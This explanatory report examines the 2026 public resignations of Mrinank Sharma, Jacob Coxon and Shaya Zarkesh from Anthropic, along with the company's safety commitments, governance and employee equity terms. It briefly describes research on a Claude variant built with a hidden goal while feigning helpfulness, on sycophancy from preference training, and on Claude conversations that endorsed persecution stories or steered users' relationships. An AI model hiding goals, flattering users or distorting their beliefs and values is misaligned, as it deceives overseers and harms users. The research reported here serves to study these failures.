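# Public resignations from Anthropic and the scrutiny of a lab founded on safety

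## What is Anthropic, and what did it promise about safety?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. It makes Claude, a family of language models that people use through a chatbot and that businesses build into their own software. The company works at the frontier, meaning on the most capable AI systems at a given time, and its closest rival is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Anthropic's leaders warn that such systems could cause a catastrophe. In 2026 several employees left and published their reasons, among them Mrinank Sharma in February, Jacob Coxon in September and Shaya Zarkesh, whose open letter appeared around 1 December. Much of the argument over these departures is about whether Anthropic has kept to what it said about itself in its first years.

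Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei, now chief executive, had run OpenAI's safety team, and his sister Daniela, now president, had been its vice president of safety and policy. According to The New Indian Express's *Five things to know about Anthropic*, they and several colleagues left in December 2020 after disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership over how AI should be built, and launched Anthropic four weeks later. The other five founders were Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Jack Clark. Some early coverage gives a larger number. AI Business's *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counted everyone who had moved from OpenAI by then, including non-founders.

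The public account of the split comes mostly from those who left OpenAI. They told the American news site Vox for a July 2023 profile that they had wanted to build a company that put safety first from the beginning. OpenAI declined to comment for the profile. Anthropic (2021) announced itself on 28 May 2021, with $124 million from investors, and described itself as "an AI safety and research company". Dario Amodei said he expected it to focus on research for now.

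Anthropic's reputation for safety has lasted. In September 2026, Reuters wrote that the company had "long positioned itself as the virtuous AI company" (*Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, carried by The Straits Times). A safety-branded lab is a company whose public identity rests on being more careful about AI risk than its competitors. The term describes how a company presents itself and what outsiders have come to expect of it, not whether it is in fact more careful.

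### The founding argument

*Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, was Anthropic's fullest early explanation of why it builds a technology it fears. The summary of its argument below includes a few points that the company and its chief executive made elsewhere.

1. Very powerful AI is probably coming, perhaps soon. The computing power that went into the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and in 2019 several of the future founders had worked out "scaling laws", which describe how models improve as they get more computing power and data. Anthropic put the chance of broadly human-level AI within ten years at more than 10 per cent. It added that the whole picture might be wrong.
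2. Nobody knows how to train such a system so that it reliably behaves well, and a race between companies or countries could lead someone to release one that does not.
3. Useful safety research needs frontier models. Some of the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also have to see how their methods hold up as models grow, and if large models do prove very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to show it. Paying for access to another company's model is not enough, because some of this work means retraining the model or examining its insides.
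4. Frontier models are expensive, so a lab that does this research needs investors and customers.
5. A successful company at the frontier can change what others do. Anthropic's phrase for this is a "race to the top", in which competitors copy one another's safety measures. Dario Amodei told TIME, in an interview that Financial Express quoted in *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender* (2026), that he hoped Anthropic's existence would cause other organisations "to become more like us". The same standing gives the company a hearing with governments that are writing rules for AI.

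*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) summed this up as the premise that the world would be better off if the people developing the technology deeply understood its risks and were willing to make sacrifices to avoid them. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and had lost confidence in its effect on the world by the time he left, but he still called the premise sincere.

The case for having careful people at the frontier is strong if powerful AI would arrive at about the same time without them, but much weaker if another well-funded competitor makes everybody hurry, because the careful lab has then helped create the conditions it was founded to manage. Anthropic acknowledged this difficulty in 2023. It wrote that it had to make every effort to keep safety research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technologies, but that too much caution would leave safety-minded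 researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. It candidly called this a balancing act, but outsiders cannot easily tell from that description when the company has struck the wrong balance.

The fourth step raises a different suspicion. Vox's reporter observed that a company's belief that it must raise billions to do safety research could look "more than a little self-serving". Kaplan's defence was that theorists go astray without an external source of truth, which for AI safety is the model itself. That explains why somebody should run experiments on frontier models, but not why the public should trust Anthropic to do so while it also has investors to satisfy. Anthropic's answer was its legal structure and its published commitments.

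### The promises

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose alongside the interests of its shareholders. According to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), its 2021 certificate of incorporation gave that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The wording changed in later certificates, and by 2023 the company was describing the purpose as the long-term benefit of humanity.

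Anthropic explained in 2023 that the law of Delaware, where it is incorporated, expressly permits directors to balance shareholders' interests with the public good, but does not make them directly accountable to anyone except stockholders. The Los Angeles Times, in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), described this status more strongly, as a legal obligation to strike that balance. On Anthropic's account, a board that held back a profitable model on safety grounds would have some protection if shareholders sued, but members of the public who thought the board reckless would gain no comparable power over it.

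Anthropic meant a second body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), to supply the missing accountability. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which the company published in September 2023, describes a group of five trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust holds a special class of stock that it cannot sell and that pays no dividend, but that gives it the right to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number was to rise in stages until the trust chose a majority of the board, within four years at the latest. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, who included Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, and Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI risk. After that, the trustees would elect their own successors.

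Anthropic meant the trust for extreme events and did not expect it to interfere in ordinary business. Its example was making sure that the company's leaders tested future models for catastrophic risks when they might prefer to be first to market. Anthropic also called the trust "an experiment" and allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. By the time of the stock market listing in November 2026, the plan was for the trust to elect four of seven directors, though the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the listing documents as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

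On 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which tied the development and release of stronger models to safety measures. The policy set out "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The more dangerous a model's abilities, such as substantial help to someone planning a mass-casualty attack, the stricter the security and testing the company had to have in place before training or releasing it. If Anthropic became able to build stronger models before it could meet those standards, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", whatever its competitors did.

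That last undertaking, the unilateral pause commitment, matters more to the later criticism than anything else in the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a short statement that followed the policy, called it perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The reasoning was that a company that had to stop until it solved a safety problem would have a commercial motive to solve it, and that if other labs adopted the same rule, competition would push all of them towards safety. A footnote in the policy added that although another company's model might pose a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, and it no longer includes the commitment.

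Anthropic's early position on speeding up AI was looser. In the March 2023 statement, the company said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, and it began to release the model only when the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. The statement expressed a wish and described past practice, but it did not rule out ever selling the most capable model on the market. Whether the company's leaders promised more in private is disputed.

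In the same statement, Anthropic described a range of possible futures, from one where existing safety methods are nearly sufficient to one where the problem is essentially unsolvable. In the worst case, it said, its job would be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous systems. Because signs of that case might be sudden and hard to spot, the company said it should act as if it might be in the worst case until it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

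### Who does what inside the company

The employees who have left held different jobs, and what a person can credibly report depends partly on the job.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of data, mostly text. The people who work on it decide what data to include and how to use computing power efficiently. Later stages of training turn the pretrained model into a usable assistant. One of these is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Zarkesh worked on this before he led a team that built internal research tools. Anthropic uses the term "capabilities research" for work that makes models better at tasks in general. Staff in these roles are well placed to see how quickly the next model is improving.

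Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Some alignment researchers invent training methods to do this, and others try to show that the methods have failed. A Vox reporter watched Evan Hubinger, one of the second group, plan a version of Claude with a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible while appearing merely helpful. He wanted to find out whether standard training would remove the deception. Alignment research can overlap with capabilities research. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers makes it better behaved but also easier to sell. Anthropic has acknowledged a long-running debate over whether that technique counted as safety research, and the company thinks it did.

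Safeguards staff try to prevent misuse of, and harm from, models that are already in use or soon will be. They worry mainly about what people may do with a model, while alignment researchers worry mainly about what it may do of its own accord. Examples of safeguards work in the 2023 policy include automated filters that catch harmful requests and answers, expert testers who attack a model before release, and deadlines for responding to "jailbreaks", tricks users find to get past a model's refusals.

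Policy staff explain to governments and the public what developments the company expects, comment on proposed laws and help write positions such as the 2023 statement on scaling, which began as a response to a British government proposal. They know firsthand what Anthropic tells lawmakers but may know little about the details of a training run. The reverse is often true of pretraining researchers. A resignation letter therefore deserves more weight on matters close to its writer's own work than on the company as a whole.

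### Why shares tie staff to a private company

Technology companies commonly pay employees partly in shares, which they hand over gradually on a vesting schedule. Under a typical American schedule, vesting takes four years and employees receive nothing until the end of the first. Suppose a researcher joins on these terms with a promise of 4,800 shares, or 100 a month. If she leaves after eleven months, she gets none. If she leaves after eighteen, she keeps 1,800 and gives up the other 3,000. When the company's value is rising fast, the shares she gives up can be worth far more than her salary.

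Shares tie employees more closely to a company when it is private. Private shares have no public price or ready buyer and usually change hands only when the company allows it, so an employee can be rich on paper but unable to sell. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* (2026) reports that some Anthropic staff had sold part of their holdings privately to investors before the listing. But trading on the stock market began only on 19 November 2026. Sharma and Coxon had resigned by then, and so had Zarkesh, who dated his departure to about three months before his letter. Anyone who left earlier in the year with vested shares still had a financial stake in the company's success, and anyone with unvested shares had, on ordinary terms, forfeited them.

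## Who has left Anthropic with a public statement, and who left without one?

Only three people appear to have publicly resigned from Anthropic between its founding in 2021 and December 2026, all of them in 2026. A public resignation here means one in which the employee publishes their reasons, either when leaving or afterward.

| Name | Job at Anthropic | Time there | Statement | Main reason given | Next step |
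|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma | Head of the Safeguards Research Team | 2023 to February 2026 | Letter on the social platform X, February 2026 | A world "in peril", the difficulty of living by one's values, and a wish to explore other questions | Return to Britain and a poetry degree |
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher | About four months, to September 2026 | Thread on X, 7 or 8 September 2026 | AI companies are racing towards systems that could kill everyone | No new job reported at the time |
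| Shaya Zarkesh | Reinforcement learning researcher, then head of a research infrastructure team | October 2024 to about late August 2026 | Open letter on his own website, dated 26 November 2026 and updated on 1 December | He was no longer confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed | Three months of conversations with staff at other labs, AI safety people and journalists |

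The list may be incomplete, since it could easily miss someone who explained a departure in a short post that no news outlet covered. No member of Anthropic's policy staff is known to have resigned publicly, so none of the three statements comes from someone whose job was to deal with governments.

The sources disagree on the date of Coxon's thread. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) places it on Monday, 7 September, while the Associated Press story *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026) places it on the Tuesday. Zarkesh, whose letter came last, probably left before Coxon.

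Only Sharma held a safety post. According to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, he had led the Safeguards Research Team since its formation in early 2025. PC Gamer's headline, *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*, overstated his role, since he ran one research team, not all of the company's safety work. Coxon worked on pretraining, and Zarkesh began with reinforcement learning for "computer use", which trains a model to operate a computer as a person would. Both men had helped make Claude more capable, so the three departures were not an exodus of safety researchers.

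### Protests, warnings and ordinary moves

Coxon resigned in protest over what Anthropic and its competitors were doing, and he said so when he left.

Zarkesh belongs in the same group, though less clearly. He wrote that he had left "in part" because he had lost confidence in Anthropic's effect on the world, but gave no other reasons. He also wrote that his doubts grew much firmer in the three months after he left, so a reader cannot always tell which of the criticisms in his letter he already held in August.

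Sharma left for personal reasons. He wanted to write poetry and, for a while, to become "invisible". He also included a warning in his resignation letter. In the letter, as quoted by PC Gamer, he described pressure within the organisation "to set aside what matters most", but said that he and society at large faced the same pressure. He did not name any decision by Anthropic as the cause of his departure.

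Others left at around the same time for reasons that seem ordinary. Harsh Mehta, an engineer, and Behnam Neyshabur, an AI scientist, went to a new venture, and Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher, went to OpenAI. The press often mentioned all three alongside Sharma. PC Gamer wrote that his exit came "hot on the heels" of theirs, but added that they seemed to be staying in or around the AI industry. Grouping the four departures makes them look like a joint protest, though only Sharma resigned with a warning.

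Scandinaro's departure is the easiest to misread. He was a safety researcher who left a safety-branded lab for its main rival, and he may have been making a point or may equally have been offered a better job. Calling his departure an ordinary move means only that he gave no public reason of conscience for it. The same caution applies to everyone who has left Anthropic quietly, since their silence is weak evidence of whether they were content or disagreed with the company.

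### How many people leave

According to the blogger thezvi, Anthropic's listing documents give a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September 2026. The three public resignations amount to roughly one for every 1,800 employees. Public resignation looks very rare by this measure partly because most of those employees had barely had time to become disillusioned.

Anthropic has grown fast. Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly* that it went from 85 employees to 300 in one year, apparently 2023. Contrary Research cites Dario Amodei as saying that it then grew from about 300 to 950 in less than a year, before deliberately slowing its hiring. The slowdown was temporary. An organisation chart by Palazzolo, in *Anthropic*, last updated in May 2026, put the staff at around 3,000. If that count covers the same kinds of worker as the September count in the listing documents, more than two in five of September's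 employees had joined since May.

Sharma therefore joined a company of at most a few hundred people, and Coxon joined one of about 3,000. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, when the headcount was nearly 950. He calls himself an early employee, which was a fair description by 2026.

The number of people who leave is a better comparison. Anthropic's total is hard to establish, but Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical workers, estimated that Anthropic hired 22 people for each one it lost in 2025, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). If Anthropic's ratio had also held for the whole company between May and September 2026, the net gain of about 2,300 people would have involved roughly 110 departures, including Coxon and Zarkesh. This estimate is crude, because Zeki counted only research and advanced engineering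 staff and the ratio may have changed in 2026, but it suggests that few people who leave make a public statement.

The ratio also exaggerates the difference between labs. A company that is hiring quickly will have many hires per departure even if people leave at an ordinary rate. Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction. It found that research and engineering headcount had grown by about 152 per cent a year at Anthropic and 97 per cent at OpenAI. If a lab makes *r* hires for each departure, then each departure goes with a net gain of *r* − 1 people, so the share of staff who leave in a year is the growth rate divided by *r* − 1:

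- Anthropic: 152% ÷ 21 ≈ 7% of the staff it had at the start of the year
- OpenAI: 97% ÷ 4.7 ≈ 21%

On these numbers, OpenAI's technical staff left at about three times the rate of Anthropic's, rather than the nearly four times that the raw ratios suggest. Both percentages are imprecise because the growth rates are averages over several years, while the ratios cover only 2025. Zeki also relied on public information about 20,900 people at ten companies and excluded managers, executives and non-technical staff, so its figures would miss a departure from the policy team.

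People more often quote an older figure from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which found that 80 per cent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. The data came from LinkedIn profiles, which people do not always keep up to date. Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, specifies that the 80 per cent covered people hired between 2021 and early 2023, when Anthropic probably had about a hundred employees. Around twenty people would therefore have left, and none of the three people in the table was among them.

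SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, so Scandinaro moved in the less common direction.

Both sets of figures support Zarkesh's remark that "not many people leave Anthropic", but they do not show why. SignalFire credited the company's culture and the freedom it gives researchers. But DeepMind staff told Nolan that colleagues were leaving partly because they were attracted by shares in companies that had not yet gone public, including Anthropic. Such shares can also give Anthropic's own employees a reason to stay.

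### Why public statements undercount disagreement

An employee who disagrees with Anthropic has to decide whether to leave and then whether to say why. Different pressures bear on each decision.

Unvested shares discourage leaving. Coxon said that Anthropic employees had to stay for six months before any of their stock vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. That is half the usual American waiting period, but he had been there for only four months. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, reported that he had given up his equity, which meant shares he would have started to own two months later. On the same terms, everyone who had joined since May, more than two in five employees, still owned none of their Anthropic shares at the end of September. Most of them presumably had no wish to leave, but any who did had a strong reason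 to wait.

Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* contrasts Coxon with researchers elsewhere, especially at Google, who resigned over safety after years in the job, once their shares had vested. It also notes that he still held shares in his previous employer, OpenAI, which he criticised as well.

Vested shares discourage former employees from speaking publicly. Before the stock market listing, those with large holdings stood to lose money by making a damaging statement. The listing should gradually weaken this motive as former employees become able to sell. If the motive has mattered much, more criticism from people who left earlier should appear in 2027.

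Confidentiality makes it harder for former staff to give evidence. Technology companies routinely forbid them to reveal trade secrets, and at an AI lab those include much of what an outsider would need to check a complaint. Zarkesh gives the example of "perplexity loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text. He writes that the rate at which it improves from one model to the next is among the most closely guarded information at frontier labs. A pretraining researcher who believed that progress was dangerously fast would want to cite that rate. A vague resignation letter may therefore mean either that the writer has nothing specific to report or that the specifics are confidential.

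Loyalty is harder to measure but probably matters a lot at a company that recruits people for their altruism. Zarkesh found it "deeply unsettling" to consider that work he had been proud of might have done harm, and he recognised how much he had been rationalising only after he left. An employee may also think that a critic is more useful on the inside. Nolan reported that two senior safety researchers at Anthropic publicly endorsed parts of Coxon's warning without resigning. In July 2026 a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI development had more than 1,300 signatories from frontier labs, including some from Anthropic. Signing it did not necessarily put them at odds with their employers, but far more people were willing to express concern than to give up their jobs over it.

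Some complaints also stay inside the company by design, and outsiders would not normally learn of them. By 2024 Anthropic had an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Reports went by default to the executive in charge of the policy, then co-founder Sam McCandlish. Employees who did not trust him to handle a report could take it to the board instead.

### The non-disparagement agreements

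Until 2024, Anthropic also used non-disparagement agreements, which forbade some former employees from criticising the company.

The subject came up because of OpenAI's exit agreement. In May 2024 Willison (2024) posted an account by someone who had seen it. The agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all the shares they had already earned, which were likely to be worth millions of dollars.

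Users of LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, then pressed Anthropic about its own practice, and McCandlish replied. He wrote that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested shares. He conceded that routine use of such terms conflicted with the company's mission, and said that Anthropic had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June, two weeks after the OpenAI terms became public.

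Companies usually offer severance agreements to people they dismiss or lay off, giving extra pay in return for certain promises. A person who turned down Anthropic's terms would have lost that extra pay but kept any shares already earned, whereas at OpenAI a refusal put those shares at risk. Many people who resigned voluntarily from Anthropic may never have seen such a clause, and one employee who left in mid-2023 reportedly was not offered one. McCandlish did not say how many people had signed, or whether anyone who resigned voluntarily had been asked to.

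The two companies were closer on secrecy. McCandlish first expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could say they had signed. A former employee replied that his was clear and explicitly forbade him to discuss its existence or its terms. In a second comment, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was "not claiming" that it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. The former employee's account therefore stands, and McCandlish's first statement had made the practice sound milder than it was. Anthropic released the former employee from his entire agreement.

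The company also told everyone else who had signed that they were free to say so, and promised not to enforce the terms against anyone who raised concerns about safety at Anthropic. It did not clearly extend that promise to other subjects. A former employee who wanted to criticise Anthropic's lobbying or its choice of investors would have had to judge whether the company would consider that a safety concern, or ask to be released from the terms.

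These agreements may help explain why former staff, particularly those Anthropic had dismissed, criticised the company so little in its first three years. They are a poor explanation for silence since then. Sharma, Coxon and Zarkesh all resigned well after the company began removing the terms, and they criticised it, or at least hinted at criticism, under their own names.

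## What did the head of safeguards research say when he resigned in February 2026?

Mrinank Sharma posted his resignation letter on X on Monday 9 February 2026, his last day at Anthropic. He had written it for his colleagues, and most of it is thanks, reflection and plans for a life away from AI. Reporters focused on one sentence, in which he wrote that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Whether he was accusing Anthropic depends on the words around that sentence and on what he could see from his position.

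### His work at Anthropic

According to The Telegraph India's *Anthropic AI safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigns*, Sharma holds a master's degree in machine learning from Cambridge and a doctorate from Oxford. Agarwal (2026), in *Anthropic AI engineer quits to pursue career in poetry*, adds that he had published a collection of poems and mentored research projects through MATS, an AI safety training programme. He seems to have started at Anthropic in alignment, since he recalls an August 2024 retreat of its Alignment Science Team in the letter. Some months later, the company formed the Safeguards Research Team and chose him to lead it.

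One of his early subjects was sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) traces it partly to how companies train assistants. People judge a model's answers, a second model (the "preference model") learns to predict which answers they will like, and training rewards the assistant for answers the preference model scores highly. People tend to like hearing that they are right, so an assistant trained this way can learn to praise a bad business plan because praise has scored well, although nobody at the company wanted that.

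Sharma described his work on bioterrorism only in outline. He said he had developed defences against people using AI to make biological weapons, helped put them into systems that customers were using, and written "one of the first AI safety cases". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and aircraft. This work probably brought him close to decisions about releasing models, where a safety measure can cause delay or annoy customers.

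He described his final project as a study of how AI assistants "could make us less human or distort our humanity". This was evidently *Who's in Charge?*, which he published in January 2026 with another Anthropic researcher and two from outside the company. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions do not match their values. It gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, or talk them out of caring about it. It might also draft a public comment for them that misstates their view, in which case their beliefs and values would be intact but their action would not express them.

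The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using a tool called Clio that sorts and summarises conversations while protecting users' privacy. They saw one conversation at a time and usually could not tell what the user did next, so they mostly rated the *potential* for disempowerment, not actual harm. They looked for three kinds:

- **Reality distortion**, where a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs. In some conversations Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED".
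- **Value judgement distortion**, where the user hands moral judgements over to the assistant. Claude sometimes labelled people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship.
- **Action distortion**, where the user lets the assistant make decisions that depend on personal values. Some users asked for romantic messages word for word, complete with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them, and appeared to use them unchanged.

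Severe cases were rare. Reality distortion, the most common severe kind, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. About one in 300 conversations, or roughly 5,000, showed a severely vulnerable user. The study does not count vulnerability as disempowerment, but vulnerability makes disempowerment more likely. The problems clustered in personal subjects such as relationships and health. Sharma and colleagues pointed out that even low rates affect many people when AI use is so widespread. They also found that some users later regretted sending messages Claude had written for them, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

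The researchers also examined conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to the average conversation. In another test, a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. Training an assistant to win immediate approval, which also produces flattery, could therefore make the problem worse without the company noticing.

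The share of worrying conversations in the feedback data rose over the year, particularly after May 2025. The rise coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but the researchers did not attribute it to them. A change in who was giving feedback, or in how much users trusted AI, could also explain it.

This study is the closest Sharma's published work comes to a specific warning about Anthropic's product. In the letter, he listed it among his achievements and thanked his colleagues for their trust. He did not suggest that anyone had tried to stop him publishing it or ignored its results.

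### The letter, from thanks to poem

Later the same week, Sharma reproduced the letter, with its four footnotes, in *Why I Left Anthropic*, a post on his Substack newsletter. He begins by praising his colleagues for qualities including their sincerity, kindness and willingness to make difficult decisions. He writes that he has "achieved what I wanted to here". After listing his research, he says he was especially proud of recent efforts to help the company live up to its values through "internal transparency mechanisms", but he does not explain what these were.

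He then warns that "the world is in peril", not only from AI or biological weapons but from many connected crises happening at once. He says humanity's wisdom has to grow as fast as its power to affect the world, or it will face the consequences. In the first footnote, he calls these crises together a "poly-crisis", with a "meta-crisis" underneath them. He recommends *First Principles and First Values* by David J. Temple, a pseudonym shared by several authors.

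Sharma also writes that, while at Anthropic, he repeatedly saw how difficult people find it to act on their values. He saw this in himself, in the organisation, which he says faced constant pressures, and in society at large. In his second footnote, attached to the remark about pressures, he writes that he had discussed the matter in more detail in two papers for colleagues. One was called *Planning for Ambiguous and High-Risk Worlds*, and the other, whose title points more directly at the company, was *Strengthening our safety mission via internal transparency and accountability*. He would have liked to share them, but confidentiality agreements prevented him.

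The rest of the letter is about his own future. He wanted to work in a way that felt "fully in my integrity" and to explore questions that seemed essential to him. He did not know what would come next, but he hoped to write, perhaps take a poetry degree, and do more coaching and community work. He wanted his writing to treat "poetic truth" and scientific truth as equally valid, and thought both had something to contribute to the development of new technology. In the footnotes, he discusses a Mary Oliver poem he had once read aloud to colleagues and credits the Buddhist teacher Rob Burbea for the phrase "ways of knowing". The letter ends with William Stafford's poem *The Way It Is*, about a thread that a person follows through life and that others find hard to see.

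### What he alleged and what he left out

Sharma made one factual claim about Anthropic, that people there constantly face pressure to set aside what matters most. He also implied that they sometimes give in, by saying he had seen how hard it was for them to act on their values. Both statements appear in the part of the letter that explains his departure, so they were among his reasons for leaving.

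In his letter, he did not name any decision, model, policy or manager. He did not accuse the company of misleading the public or of releasing a model with inadequate safeguards, and he did not say where the pressure came from. Investors are an obvious possibility, but deadlines, competitors' releases or an ordinary reluctance to argue with colleagues would also fit his words. Anthropic dropped the unilateral pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy about two weeks after he left, but he did not mention that policy.

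The passage about the world in peril is not a complaint about Anthropic. Many people who work on AI talk in similar terms while continuing to build it. For example, *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) quotes Dylan Scandinaro, the safety researcher who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI that month, warning of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" as he announced his new job.

The second footnote deserves more attention than it got, because the two internal documents it mentions are the only part of the letter that somebody could follow up. A director, a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust or an outside evaluator could ask to read them, and Anthropic could publish them. PC Gamer and Landymore both wrote about the philosophy book in the first footnote but not about these documents.

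Their titles suggest that Sharma thought the company needed more internal transparency and accountability to keep to its safety mission. But the titles alone don't show whether the documents describe serious failures or make constructive proposals of the kind senior staff routinely write. If the documents contain proposals, some may have led to the transparency mechanisms he was proud of.

The footnote may also explain why the letter is so general. Sharma was probably free to criticise the company by then, but his confidentiality agreements would have kept him from disclosing the evidence for any criticism.

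### How the coverage sharpened it

Many reports turned this cautious passage into an accusation. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic's head of safeguards research warns of declining company values on departure*, introduced the idea of decline. Sharma had described a difficulty he saw "throughout my time here", which would mean it was already there when he arrived. The Canadian outlet Global News made a similar change in *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. It paired him with Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI that week, and wrote that both feared the "erosion of guiding principles".

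The American Bazaar, a news site for Indian Americans, went further. Its report, which at one point calls Sharma "Shah", claimed that he had "insinuated" a difference between what Anthropic seems to say publicly about AI safety and what it does at work. Sharma did not compare the company's public statements with its conduct, and he included himself and the rest of society among those who struggle to act on their values. A reader may still infer such a difference, because a company that advertises its values and struggles to act on them does have some gap between the two.

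Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) made a smaller change that substantially altered Sharma's meaning. It reported that "the safety team" constantly faced pressures, where Sharma had written "the organization". Semafor's version implies that other parts of Anthropic were pressuring the safety team. Sharma's wording applies to everyone at the company, perhaps including the people who set its commercial targets.

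The timing encouraged such readings. Anthropic had released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, a few days earlier and was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of $350 billion. Business Today, an Indian magazine, wrote that according to "industry observers" the push to release products quickly might have compromised the safety measures that Sharma's team maintained. It did not name the observers or give an example. NDTV quoted an X user who supposed that safety staff leave after enough internal disputes are decided in favor of growth. That may have happened to Sharma, but neither report offered evidence beyond his letter and the timing of his resignation.

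Some coverage was more careful. The Telegraph India quoted the whole sentence about values and described it as a reflection on how hard it is to match values with action inside organisations.

### A guarded warning, a change of vocation or too vague to use

Readers who see the letter as a guarded warning can point to Sharma's job and the second footnote. He led a team that worked to reduce harm from Anthropic's models. He reported pressure inside the company and said he had written about it in documents he could not release. He had no need to mention those documents if he was leaving only to write poetry. The letter's praise is only weak evidence against this reading, because a person can admire their colleagues and still believe the company is under too much strain.

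Others saw the resignation as a personal change of vocation. Agarwal reported that Sharma had resigned "to pursue his passion for poetry". Sharma had been bringing related ideas into his research for Anthropic before he decided to pursue them elsewhere. *Who's in Charge?* opens with a quotation from Kierkegaard and cites the teacher Burbea and the pseudonymous author Temple, who both reappear in the footnotes to the letter. It also borrows a term for the capacity to sense what matters from the psychiatrist and writer Iain McGilchrist.

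McGilchrist's *AI and me and a hero called Mrinank* was one of the most sympathetic responses to the letter, though he was praising a man who admired his work. A commentator in South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) called the letter a "moral resignation", closer to a lament than to an accusation. That interpretation accounts for both the letter's poetry and the pressure it describes.

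The harshest readers thought the text was too vague to be evidence of anything. Landymore found it "painfully devoid of specifics", but saw hints of tension over safety. Gizmodo complained that the threat Sharma warned about was "mostly undefined". A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Anthropic AI Safety Lead Can’t Hack It*, noted that Sharma had also declined to comment to Forbes.

Critics also looked for a selfish motive. Landymore wrote that such resignations are often advertisements for the person leaving or for their next company, but conceded that if Sharma had an ulterior motive, it did not seem to have much to do with AI. PC Gamer joked that perhaps his shares had just vested. On an ordinary four-year schedule, someone who joined in 2023 would have owned about half to three-quarters of his first share grant by February 2026 and given up the rest by leaving. Leaving therefore probably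 cost him money, which suggests he was sincere, but he could have been just as sincere about wanting to write.

The letter supports reading Sharma's resignation as both a warning and a change of vocation. It is reasonable evidence that a senior safety researcher felt pressure at Anthropic and wanted more accountability inside the company. As sceptics rightly say, it cannot show whether Anthropic made any particular decision badly, because Sharma didn't describe any.

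### Replies and later statements

Anthropic had not officially commented when Business Today published its report, and no later reply from the company to the letter is known. Ethan Perez, a colleague at Anthropic, praised Sharma's work in remarks that Elliott included in a report for the British radio station LBC. The praise supports Sharma's account of his contributions, but it doesn't show whether he was right about the pressures.

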